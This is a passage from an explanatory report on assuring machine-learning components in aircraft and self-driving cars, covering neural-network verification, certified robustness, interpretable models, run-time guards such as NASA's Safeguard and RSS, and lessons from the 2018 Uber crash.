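Difficulty depends less on the number of weights than on how many units could be either on or off within the region, because the tool may have to split those units. VGG-16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most units fixed on or off. Transformers, the design behind large language models, are harder to verify for their size because they use more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformers in the table have fewer than 80,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

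The table makes the tools look somewhat weaker on images than they are. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the image sets, after removing the problems that a basic method could solve, and allowed only about 100 seconds for each of the rest. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The road-sign result is still discouraging, since no tool found a proof for any of the 45 problems.

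A regulator would also have to trust the tools. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample, and the designers of the transformer set had removed the problems for which they could find one, so ACT's score does not settle whether its proofs were correct. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

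Many tools also model the network as if it used exact arithmetic. The aircraft's computer rounds its results, so a property that holds by a very narrow margin in the proof may fail in flight.

### The missing specification for perception

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The tool tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for a sample image x₀ and every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most a small amount ε. In the transformer problems, ε is 1/255 of the full range of brightness, the smallest difference that an ordinary digital image can record.

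Such a proof shows that the network is consistent near the sample, which is useful protection against adversarial examples, but it does not cover images far from any sample. If the network misses a pedestrian in x₀, a proof of robustness only shows that it misses the same pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too. The region also matches real conditions poorly, since a raindrop changes a few pixels by a large amount. One set of competition problems models real camera movement for indoor robots, but only over distances of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

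Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, point out that certification calls for global robustness, which means that a small change to any possible input must not change the output. No useful classifier could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. Someone could turn a picture of one airport sign into a picture of another through a long series of tiny changes, and the classifier's answer has to change at some step. To specify where, engineers would need a definition of which images show which sign.

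For ACAS Xu, an engineer can express "straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed, because those are the network's inputs. A camera network's inputs are pixel brightnesses, and nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out every arrangement of pixels showing a pedestrian. Gariel and colleagues say that a requirement such as good performance in all weather is difficult or impossible to state formally.

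Cofer considers perception a strength of neural networks but also the hardest function to verify. For networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, he proposes approval at criticality levels up to A, supported by proof or extremely dense testing. He does not expect complex networks to meet the same objectives yet.

Some researchers use a second network, called a generator, to stand in for the missing formula. In one set of competition problems, the generator creates a picture of the road from five numbers, which are the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that vary the surroundings. The tool then analyses the generator together with a network that estimates the distance from the picture, so the property can be stated using only those five numbers. The best tools proved the property in 8 of the 21 problems and refuted it in 12. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can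 produce. Showing that these include everything a real camera might see would require the same missing description of the world. Proposals to prove general AI systems safe also need such a description.

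## Restricting the model, and what it costs in performance

Verification tools work much better on some networks than on others, so a developer can choose a network that suits the tools by giving up size, flexibility or, in the extreme case, learning altogether. For some tasks this barely reduces performance, while for others the component can no longer perform the task.

### Smaller networks

The mildest restriction is to use a small network with few inputs. This makes much of exhaustive verification possible again, because current tools can prove or disprove most properties of a network the size of those in ACAS Xu within minutes. Traceability is still missing, since a small network's weights correspond to written requirements no better than a large network's do.

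*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a learned component with a narrow task. It identifies the lights connected to a shared aircraft computer by measuring how voltage varies with current, a relationship that differs between LED colours. One network compresses the measured curve into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct the curve from them. A large error suggests that the device is unlike those in the training data. Another network then classifies the colour. The hazard analysis rates mistaking some other device for a light as potentially catastrophic, because the computer could start a fire by driving that device incorrectly.

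Luettig and colleagues met key objectives of EASA's learning assurance, but they concluded that existing aerospace standards do not apply directly even in this case, partly because data specify the network's behaviour. The task may not need a network, since a conventional program can often do tasks that are simple enough for a small network. Engineers who know the curve for each colour could probably store the curves with tolerances and compare each measurement with them. The designers of ACAS Xu likewise started with a table that worked.

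### Monotone networks

A network is monotone if raising an input can never lower the output. Designers can guarantee this by allowing no negative weights and using only units whose output never falls as their input rises, such as ReLU.

Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's landing distance from its weight, approach speed and tailwind, each of which should make the distance longer. If the network is monotone, raising any of these inputs never lowers the estimate. Its largest estimate for weights up to 4,000 kilograms, speeds up to 80 knots and tailwinds up to 10 knots is therefore the one at those three limits. A single calculation finds it, and another at the lower limits finds the smallest estimate. An ordinary network would need a verification tool to establish these bounds.

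Monotone design also restores a little traceability. An engineer can link the requirement that a heavier aircraft never get a shorter estimate to a rule about the model's weights, and a reviewer can check in seconds that the weights follow it.

The simplest version of this design can represent only curves that get steeper, although designers can avoid this by using other kinds of unit. A more serious limit is that few requirements for perception call for an output that consistently rises or falls as an input increases. For example, making a pixel brighter does not consistently make it more or less likely that the image shows a pedestrian.

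### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that a network's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If L is known and small, small changes in the input can cause only small changes in the output, a guarantee that freezing cannot provide.

With this restriction, each test also limits what the network can output for nearby inputs. For example, if a network corrects airspeed readings between 0 and 200 knots and has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5, engineers can test it at every whole knot with 201 tests. Any other reading is within half a knot of a tested one, so its output is within 0.75 knots of a tested output, and the tests therefore cover the whole range. This approach becomes impractical with more inputs, because five inputs with 201 values each would need about 328 billion tests.

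*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how designers build such networks. Each layer can magnify a change in its input by at most some factor, and multiplying these factors gives a bound for the whole network. For an ordinary network this bound is usually too large to be useful. If each of 18 layers could double a change, the bound would be 2¹⁸, or 262,144. Lipschitz-bounded designs constrain the weights so that no layer can magnify a change, which gives the whole network a constant of 1.

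For a network that sorts images into classes, the bound yields a certificate, a distance within which the answer cannot change:

r = (s₁ − s₂) / (√2 · L)

s₁ is the highest score and s₂ the next highest. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a photograph a score of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat". Then r = 0.2/1.414, or about 0.141, on a scale where each brightness value runs from 0 to 1.

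A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If only one value changes, the certificate covers a change of up to 36 steps on the usual 255-step scale. If all of them change equally, it covers only about two-thirds of a step for each.

Calculating the certificate takes a single run of the network, so a system could do it for every image during operation. Like other robustness proofs, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable. Brau and colleagues explain that the method does not suit transformers in their usual form because attention, their central operation, multiplies parts of the input by one another. Its rate of change therefore has no upper limit, just as the slope of x² has none. Modified versions exist, but the researchers know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of other image networks.

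### Training for a provable bound

Certified training mostly keeps the network's design but changes the training objective. It reduces an upper bound on the loss over every permitted change to an example, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on the unchanged example.

The usual method lets each brightness value vary by up to ε and passes the resulting ranges through the network, as the simplest verification method does. It then calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible scores for the wrong ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, which makes the finished network easier for a verification tool to check. Surprisingly, training with more precise bounds produces worse networks, apparently because it makes good weights harder to find.

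Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare two networks with the same design and show that the one easier to verify is less accurate on ordinary images. They trained the first on adversarial examples alone. It classified 88.7% of ordinary test images correctly, and 72.4% under a strong attack that could change each value by 2/255. But the verification tool, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. The second network learned from the first and also had certified training. Its ordinary accuracy was 79.2%, but the tool proved it robust on 65.1% of the images. An assessor who wants proof would have to choose the second network, which makes nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary images.

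### The price on image benchmarks

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change to the image would alter the answer. Researchers usually measure it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Unrestricted networks classify more than 95% of these correctly. ImageNet is harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the best unrestricted networks classify about 90% correctly.

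*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for Lipschitz-bounded networks. Its CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights and was trained partly on artificially generated images. Its largest ImageNet networks have two billion weights.

| Source | Benchmark | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
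| Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Each value by up to 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total distance of 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | Total distance of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two ways of measuring change are not comparable. Changing all 3,072 values by 2/255 gives a total distance of about 111/255, but a total distance of 36/255 permits a larger change to any single value.

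The loss in performance is shrinking for small changes. At a total distance of 36/255, the CIFAR-10 network comes close to ordinary performance, and Hu and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as they made their networks larger. These networks don't have to be kept small, because the certificate comes from their design and no tool has to search them.

There has been little progress on larger changes. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new training methods equally carefully and found only marginal improvement at 8/255 since the basic method appeared. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the basic method certifies 35.3% of images at 8/255 and their own method certifies 35.8%. A specially designed Lipschitz network certifies 40.4% but misclassifies almost half of the unaltered photographs.

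Even these figures may overstate how well the methods perform. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. When the team tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse in every case.

Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz-bounded networks to dividing an image into labelled regions, and a training setting controls the trade-off. But no setting makes the image changes covered by the proof resemble the effects of low sun or a wet lens, so even a developer who accepted the full loss of accuracy could prove very little about how the network performs in such conditions.

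### Rudin's case for interpretable models

An interpretable model is one whose reasoning a person can follow directly. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements. An additive model adds up separate contributions, as in

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + …

where b is a constant and engineers can draw each f as a graph. Such models restore much of traceability even though training produces them. A reviewer can ask which requirement each rule or graph serves, and testers can exercise each rule as they would a branch of ordinary code.

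In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She criticized the common practice of keeping an opaque model and adding a second, simpler one to explain it. The explanation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

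Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. She reported that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or number of previous arrests. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. A rule list can match its accuracy using only age, sex and criminal record. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

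Rudin gave a general reason to expect this: for many data sets, a great many models are almost equally accurate, and a group that large is likely to include an interpretable one. Finding it takes more computing and skill, and companies have little incentive to try when they can sell a secret model. She therefore proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. A milder version of her proposal would require developers to report how well interpretable alternatives perform.

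Later evidence on tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, mostly supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was at least as accurate as the more opaque methods they tried, and its graphs showed that it treated asthma as lowering the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed people. In aviation terms this was an unintended function, and a reviewer could see it in the graphs and remove it.

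People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Assessors have more time and training than these volunteers, so the result raises more concern about users than about reviewing models before approval.

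The more serious reply to Rudin concerns perception and language. Rudin's argument depends on inputs that already mean something, and a single pixel means almost nothing. A rule list over pixels would be either useless or too long to read. Rudin pointed to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of stored examples, so a user can see, for instance, that the bird's head resembles the head in a stored example. These networks can be about as accurate as ordinary ones on such tasks. But an ordinary, opaque network calculates the resemblance, so the user sees which parts it matched without knowing why. The performance gap is wider for language, because no rule list or additive model can translate a document or answer open-ended questions. Rudin's rule would permit an opaque model in these cases, because it requires an interpretable model only where one performs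 as well.

### Leaving learning out

The strictest restriction is to use no learned components in the critical function. The Californian company Reliable Robotics has taken this approach with a system that taxis, takes off and lands a small cargo aeroplane, the Cessna Caravan, while a remote pilot supervises. Its chief executive, Robert Rose, knows the alternative well because he led the team that put Tesla's first Autopilot into production.

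Rose gave his reasons in a podcast interview, The Vertical Space's *#107 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*. The company started from the regulations. In its first months, it listed possible solutions to every technical problem and crossed out those it could not certify, including neural networks that process camera or lidar data. Rose said there was no precedent for showing that a data-collection process complied with the regulations, and researchers had not agreed on how to do it. He also saw no way to prove by analysis that such an algorithm was accurate enough.

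He included "non-deterministic algorithms" among the exclusions as well, but his objections about data and proof apply equally to a frozen network.

Reliable Robotics replaced the cameras by adapting the long-established standards under which large airliners land automatically in fog. These standards assume that nobody can see the runway. The company applied them to a small aeroplane and extended them to take-off and taxiing, so its system never has to recognise a runway in an image. To avoid other aircraft it uses radar, whose range and precision engineers can calculate from physics. In an earlier episode of The Vertical Space, *#56 Robert Rose, Reliable Robotics*, Rose described the software as ordinary conditional logic, and he told NBAA, the US business aviation association, "We don't use AI on the airplane."

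This choice fully restores the assurance principles. Reliable Robotics' certification plan uses existing regulations and needs no special conditions or exemptions, according to Aerospace Testing International's *FAA accepts Reliable Robotics plan to certify autonomous cargo aircraft*. Rose estimated that 90% to 95% of the plan matched material the FAA had already published, and the company negotiated the rest in issue papers.

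This approach required time and new equipment. No supplier would build a suitable radar on acceptable terms, so the company developed its own. It has worked with the FAA since 2017. In March 2024, AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024) gave the following year as the expected date for approval of the navigation and autoflight system. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the aeroplane was flying in New Mexico under a federal programme that allows some commercial services before certification. Avoiding machine learning removed the dispute over what evidence would count, but the company still had to produce hundreds of documents.

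Conventional code also handles only the situations that engineers have anticipated. When the interviewers pressed Rose about unanticipated situations, he answered that a developer shows a system is safe by following the approved process. The FAA judges airliners the same way, but airliners have pilots on board to deal with surprises.

Developers can also use machine learning without putting a learned component on the aircraft. Zipline, which delivers medical supplies by drone, told NBAA that it was working towards fixed code that draws on machine learning. Engineers can use a trained model to discover a good rule, write that rule as a requirement, and then trace and test it in the usual way. This approach works only for rules that people can write down.

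### Where restriction removes the function

Restricting a model reduces its performance only slightly when its inputs are quantities that engineers have already defined, such as speed, distance, voltage or age. Examples include predicting landing distance, recommending a cruising altitude and calculating many medical risk scores. A developer who chooses an opaque network for such a task should have to show what advantage it has over a monotone, additive or conventional alternative.

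When the input is an image, how much performance is lost by restricting the model depends on whether other equipment can supply the same information. An aeroplane can find a runway without a camera because surveyors have measured the runway's position, and it can detect other aircraft by radar. A car has no such substitute for judging whether the person at the kerb is a child about to run after a ball. Radar can measure the distance to the child, but recognising the child and predicting the next movement still depend on a learned component. Similarly, a system cannot read a tumour on a scan or answer a question in ordinary language without its learned component.

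Many of the applications people most want are of this second kind. Luettig and colleagues sorted the aerospace uses of AI described in 70 papers by criticality and complexity, and computer vision stood out as high in both. For these uses, a developer who insists on the existing principles has to choose between a provable network that makes too many mistakes and no network.

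## Guarding a learned component with conventional software

Guarding lets a developer keep an unrestricted network if the guard can detect danger and has a safe way to respond. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for a drone over a field but much harder for a car on a street.

### How much trust to place in the network

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective, in which engineers assume that an AI component will sometimes fail and trust it as little as possible. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which bases assurance on careful training, testing and analysis of the component itself. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby describe the contrast as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI", and urge engineers to aim for safe use, even with general-purpose models, which are harder to check from outside.

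The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives differ in how much the safety argument relies on the learned component. On a pure dependability view, the argument for the landing aid would have to hold even if the network produced random numbers, because the guard would reject them. The argument would rest entirely on evidence about the network if one took a pure trustworthiness view. Bloomfield and Rushby see a spectrum between these extremes and accept that both perspectives have merit. EASA's learning assurance and the provable networks of the previous section are closer to the trustworthiness end. A system in the middle might have a guard that uses some AI, with a simpler guard behind it, and so on down to a conventional program that engineers can fully assure.

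The idea is older than machine learning. Engineers have long used similar methods when putting commercial software of uncertain origin into critical systems, because they could not inspect how its makers had developed it.

### A fence for a drone

A geofence keeps a drone inside a permitted area or out of a forbidden one. Many commercial drones have one, but it usually relies on the autopilot's computer and sensors, so a fault that sends the drone off course can also disable the fence. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes a NASA prototype called Safeguard, which avoids this problem because it is a separate box with its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. It fits almost any drone, whatever software flies it.

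Before the flight, the operator loads the limits as polygons with a floor and a ceiling. During the flight, Safeguard repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the drone's position from its own sensors.
2. It calculates ε, the greatest distance the drone could still travel if its motors lost power at that moment.
3. It sets a terminate boundary at a distance ε from the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. It sets a warning boundary farther away, at a distance of k times ε, where the operator chooses a k greater than 1.
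4. If the drone reaches the warning boundary, Safeguard alerts the pilot or autopilot, which still has time to turn back.
5. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors.

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second, 50 metres above the ground. If it loses power, it falls for about 3.2 seconds and, ignoring air resistance, travels about 48 metres horizontally before it hits the ground. If k is 1.5, the warning comes 72 metres from the fence. The calculation uses only the drone's motion and the laws of physics, so it holds no matter how badly the autopilot performs.

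Engineers can apply the assurance principles to a program like this. For instance, the software decides whether the drone is inside a polygon by drawing a line outwards from the drone's position and counting the edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The NASA team wrote mathematical specifications for the main functions, proved many of their parts correct, and gave most functions the same names in the specification and the code so that a reviewer could match them. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, which the drone's computer does not have, so the team also tested 500 polygons with 200 points each and checked that the specification and the code disagreed only about points very close to an edge.

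NASA describes a demonstration in which Safeguard cut a drone's power in flight. The drone fell into a safety net and was damaged but possibly repairable.

### The aviation standard for guards

ASTM, a US standards organisation, published a standard for this arrangement, F3269, in 2017. It originally covered unmanned aircraft, but the current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems generally. It presents "run-time assurance", meaning checks during operation, as an alternative to the usual assurance of the design.

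Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues helped to revise the architecture, which they explain in *ASTM F3269*. A safety monitor watches the unassured function, or just the aircraft's behaviour. When the monitor detects a problem, a switch hands control to a recovery function, an assured backup that may perform less well but keeps the aircraft safe. The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the real limit, because detection and recovery take time. But if the threshold for acting is too close to normal flight, control may jump back and forth between the two functions.

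The guard needs the same criticality level that the function it bounds would have needed without a guard, so a level A function requires a level A monitor, switch and recovery function. Guarding keeps the standard of assurance the same but concentrates the work on programs small enough to make it feasible.

Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a coverage condition. Every situation where the unassured function operates must have a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or prohibit operation in that situation.

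In return, the developer gains freedom over the guarded function. An FAA software specialist contributed one of the examples prepared for the standard, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, backed up by a conventional recovery function and then by the pilot. Such an autopilot could not easily be approved under conventional assurance, because its model is not frozen. The revised standard is also meant to let developers upgrade the guarded function after approval with as little recertification as possible. Applicants may still have to persuade EASA to accept less assurance for the guarded component, but an assured guard is a stronger argument for this than a second neural network.

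### A safe distance from the car in front

A guard for a car needs a rule that separates safe driving from dangerous driving. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas, starting with the distance a car must keep from the one in front:

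d = v_r·t + ½·a·t² + (v_r + a·t)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time t to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

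Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 − 56.25 = 55.1 metres

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rear car must stay within the acceleration limit during its response time and then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports using theorem-proving software to prove the rule for movement along the road. It also reports a method of turning the model into Python code while preserving the proof. The rule does not depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a guard can apply it to commands from a neural network.

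The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed values. If the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the distance rises to 66 metres. If it might stop instantly, the distance is 111 metres, which makes normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

The model includes a similar compromise for people the car cannot see. It lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly step into its path. Without some such assumption, cars could hardly pass a parked bus. But the full model is meant to guarantee that the car will not be to blame for an accident, and a hazard analysis also has to consider the child who runs out anyway.

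### When the guard has to see

The distance formula requires the car to detect any object ahead and measure its distance and speed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this information the local model and distinguish it from the domain model, which describes how things in the world move. RSS supplies a domain model that people can read and check. A self-driving car usually gets its local model from neural networks, and if they miss a pedestrian, the guard cannot apply the formula to that pedestrian.

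The drone's guard avoids this problem because an operator gives it the fence's position and it can find its own position by conventional navigation. An operator cannot give a car's guard the positions of pedestrians before a drive, and radar alone cannot recognise them.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, had a similar difficulty with an easier task. A neural network in an unmanned aircraft uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line as it taxis. Their monitor calculates the probability that the true distance is less than two metres, so that the system can react when confidence falls. However, the monitor relates images to positions using 280 decision trees trained on images from the same simulated environments as the network. It sensibly allows for images unlike the training data, but an assessor would still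 have to ask the same questions about the monitor as about the network.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. Investigators from the NTSB, the US transport accident board, reconstructed what the software recorded from its radar and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

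| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
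| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It then predicted typical behavior for the new class, with vehicles and bicycles following their lane and unknown objects staying still. The designers had not considered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

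An RSS guard using this local model would have had little basis for intervening until the last second or two, because the model showed nobody crossing. A cruder guard that tracked any moving object without classifying it might have used the sensor data to detect that this one was approaching the car's lane. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar guard that puts a generous safety box around every object, whatever it is. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, though this is the developer's own estimate for a crash it had already studied.

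The car also had a possible guard in Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but the system was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance, but it suggests that a simpler system with its own sensors could have saved her. It doesn't show that engineers could assure such a system, and some emergency braking systems also use machine learning for perception.

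### False alarms and crude responses

Uber's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the human operator time to take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and she was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. When the delay ended, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because its designers had not allowed it to brake at full strength to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

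The delay was a bad solution to the real problem of false alarms. Suppose a guard checks the road ten times a second and wrongly reports an emergency once in a million checks. At 36,000 checks an hour, it would brake hard for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 360 such stops daily, and any of them could cause a rear-end collision. The developer can make the guard less sensitive, but it will then miss more real emergencies.

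The guard also has few possible responses. Bloomfield and Rushby report tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at intersections. Stopping can also do harm, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. Cutting the power may be acceptable for a drone over an empty field, but an airliner has no equivalent response.

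Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing argument, that a guard may not need to identify the cause of an impending accident. Accidents have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. A set of simple guards might therefore be enough if engineers could show that it always chooses the right response. But choosing between braking and swerving requires detecting what is in the next lane.

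Adding a guard also changes the main system. If a manoeuvre is safe but would trigger the emergency brakes, the main system has to use a worse one. Engineers therefore have to design the guard and the main system together, while keeping them different enough that they don't share faults.

### Two systems that fail together

If no single perception system is reliable enough, a developer can use two different ones. Suppose each misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters (1/10,000 × 1/10,000).

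Mobileye's safety argument uses similar reasoning. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one death in a billion hours of driving, which they consider impossible to demonstrate by driving alone. They propose at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object, and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 takes place in dense fog, and each system misses one pedestrian in ten in fog and none in clear weather. Each system still fails once in 10,000 encounters overall. Both fail in one foggy encounter in 100, or one encounter in 100,000 overall. That is 1,000 times as often as if their failures were independent, even though neither system influences the other.

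Engineers call this common-cause failure. If p is each system's failure rate and c is the share of its failures that also defeat the other system, then

Pr(both fail) = c·p + ((1 − c)·p)²

With p = 1/10,000, the results are as follows:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both systems fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million encounters |
| 0.1% | 9 million |
| 1% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100,000 |

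Even a common cause behind one failure in a thousand removes about nine-tenths of the expected benefit.

Testing cannot rule out such a small share. If c is 1%, a million test encounters will produce about 100 failures of each system and, on average, one failure of both. The chance of seeing no joint failure is more than one in three, and testers who see none could easily conclude that the systems are independent. Proving the rate of one in 100 million directly would take hundreds of millions of encounters, the impractical amount of testing that the second system was supposed to avoid.

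Bloomfield and Rushby agree that different systems working together are generally more reliable than one. They object to putting a figure on the benefit, because some scenes are hard for every system. In one San Francisco accident, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her several yards. Few developers would have thought to put such a scene in their test images. Tests can support modest confidence that systems fail independently, and they can reveal signs that they don't. The same limit applies to the pair of sign-reading networks that Dmitriev and colleagues proposed for level C, although level C allows a failure rate far higher than one in 100 million.

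### Several layers of protection

Diversity is more useful when the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant approaches the edge of its safe range, and an assured system that shuts the plant down. The safety argument relies on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

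Bloomfield and Rushby suggest the same structure for cars. Suppose the main system sees an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A conventional emergency system sees only an obstacle and brakes hard at close range. A learned safety system between the two could treat the object as an unknown obstacle much earlier and change lanes. It needs only modest assurance, because if it fails, the emergency system is still there. They assess the main arrangements roughly as follows:

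| Arrangement | Assurance of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Learned system alone | None |
| Conventional guard that uses the learned system's local model | None, because the guard inherits errors of perception |
| The same guard, with a local model built by two different perception systems | Weak |
| Conventional backup with its own conventional sensing | Strong, if its responses are adequate |
| Two perception systems, a guard and a conventional backup | Strong, with fewer interventions by the backup |

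The last two rows are convincing for a geofenced drone. For a car, they depend on a backup that can detect every serious hazard without machine learning, and the evidence on emergency braking suggests that nobody has one yet. The layers above the backup can reduce how often it has to intervene, but they can't provide assurance for hazards it can't detect.

### Narrower operating conditions

Developers can make guarding easier by simplifying the environment. A driverless shuttle on its own fenced track doesn't have to recognise cyclists, so a conventional guard may be enough. This restricts the system's use rather than its network, and the operator has to provide the track.

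Bloomfield and Rushby propose a less drastic version, which divides the operational design domain into small parts called micro-ODDs and gives each its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image processing to look farther ahead, and slow the car if necessary. Each guard could then raise fewer false alarms than one designed for every road. Another program has to recognise the driving conditions and select the right guard, so it needs assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, but they describe no working example.

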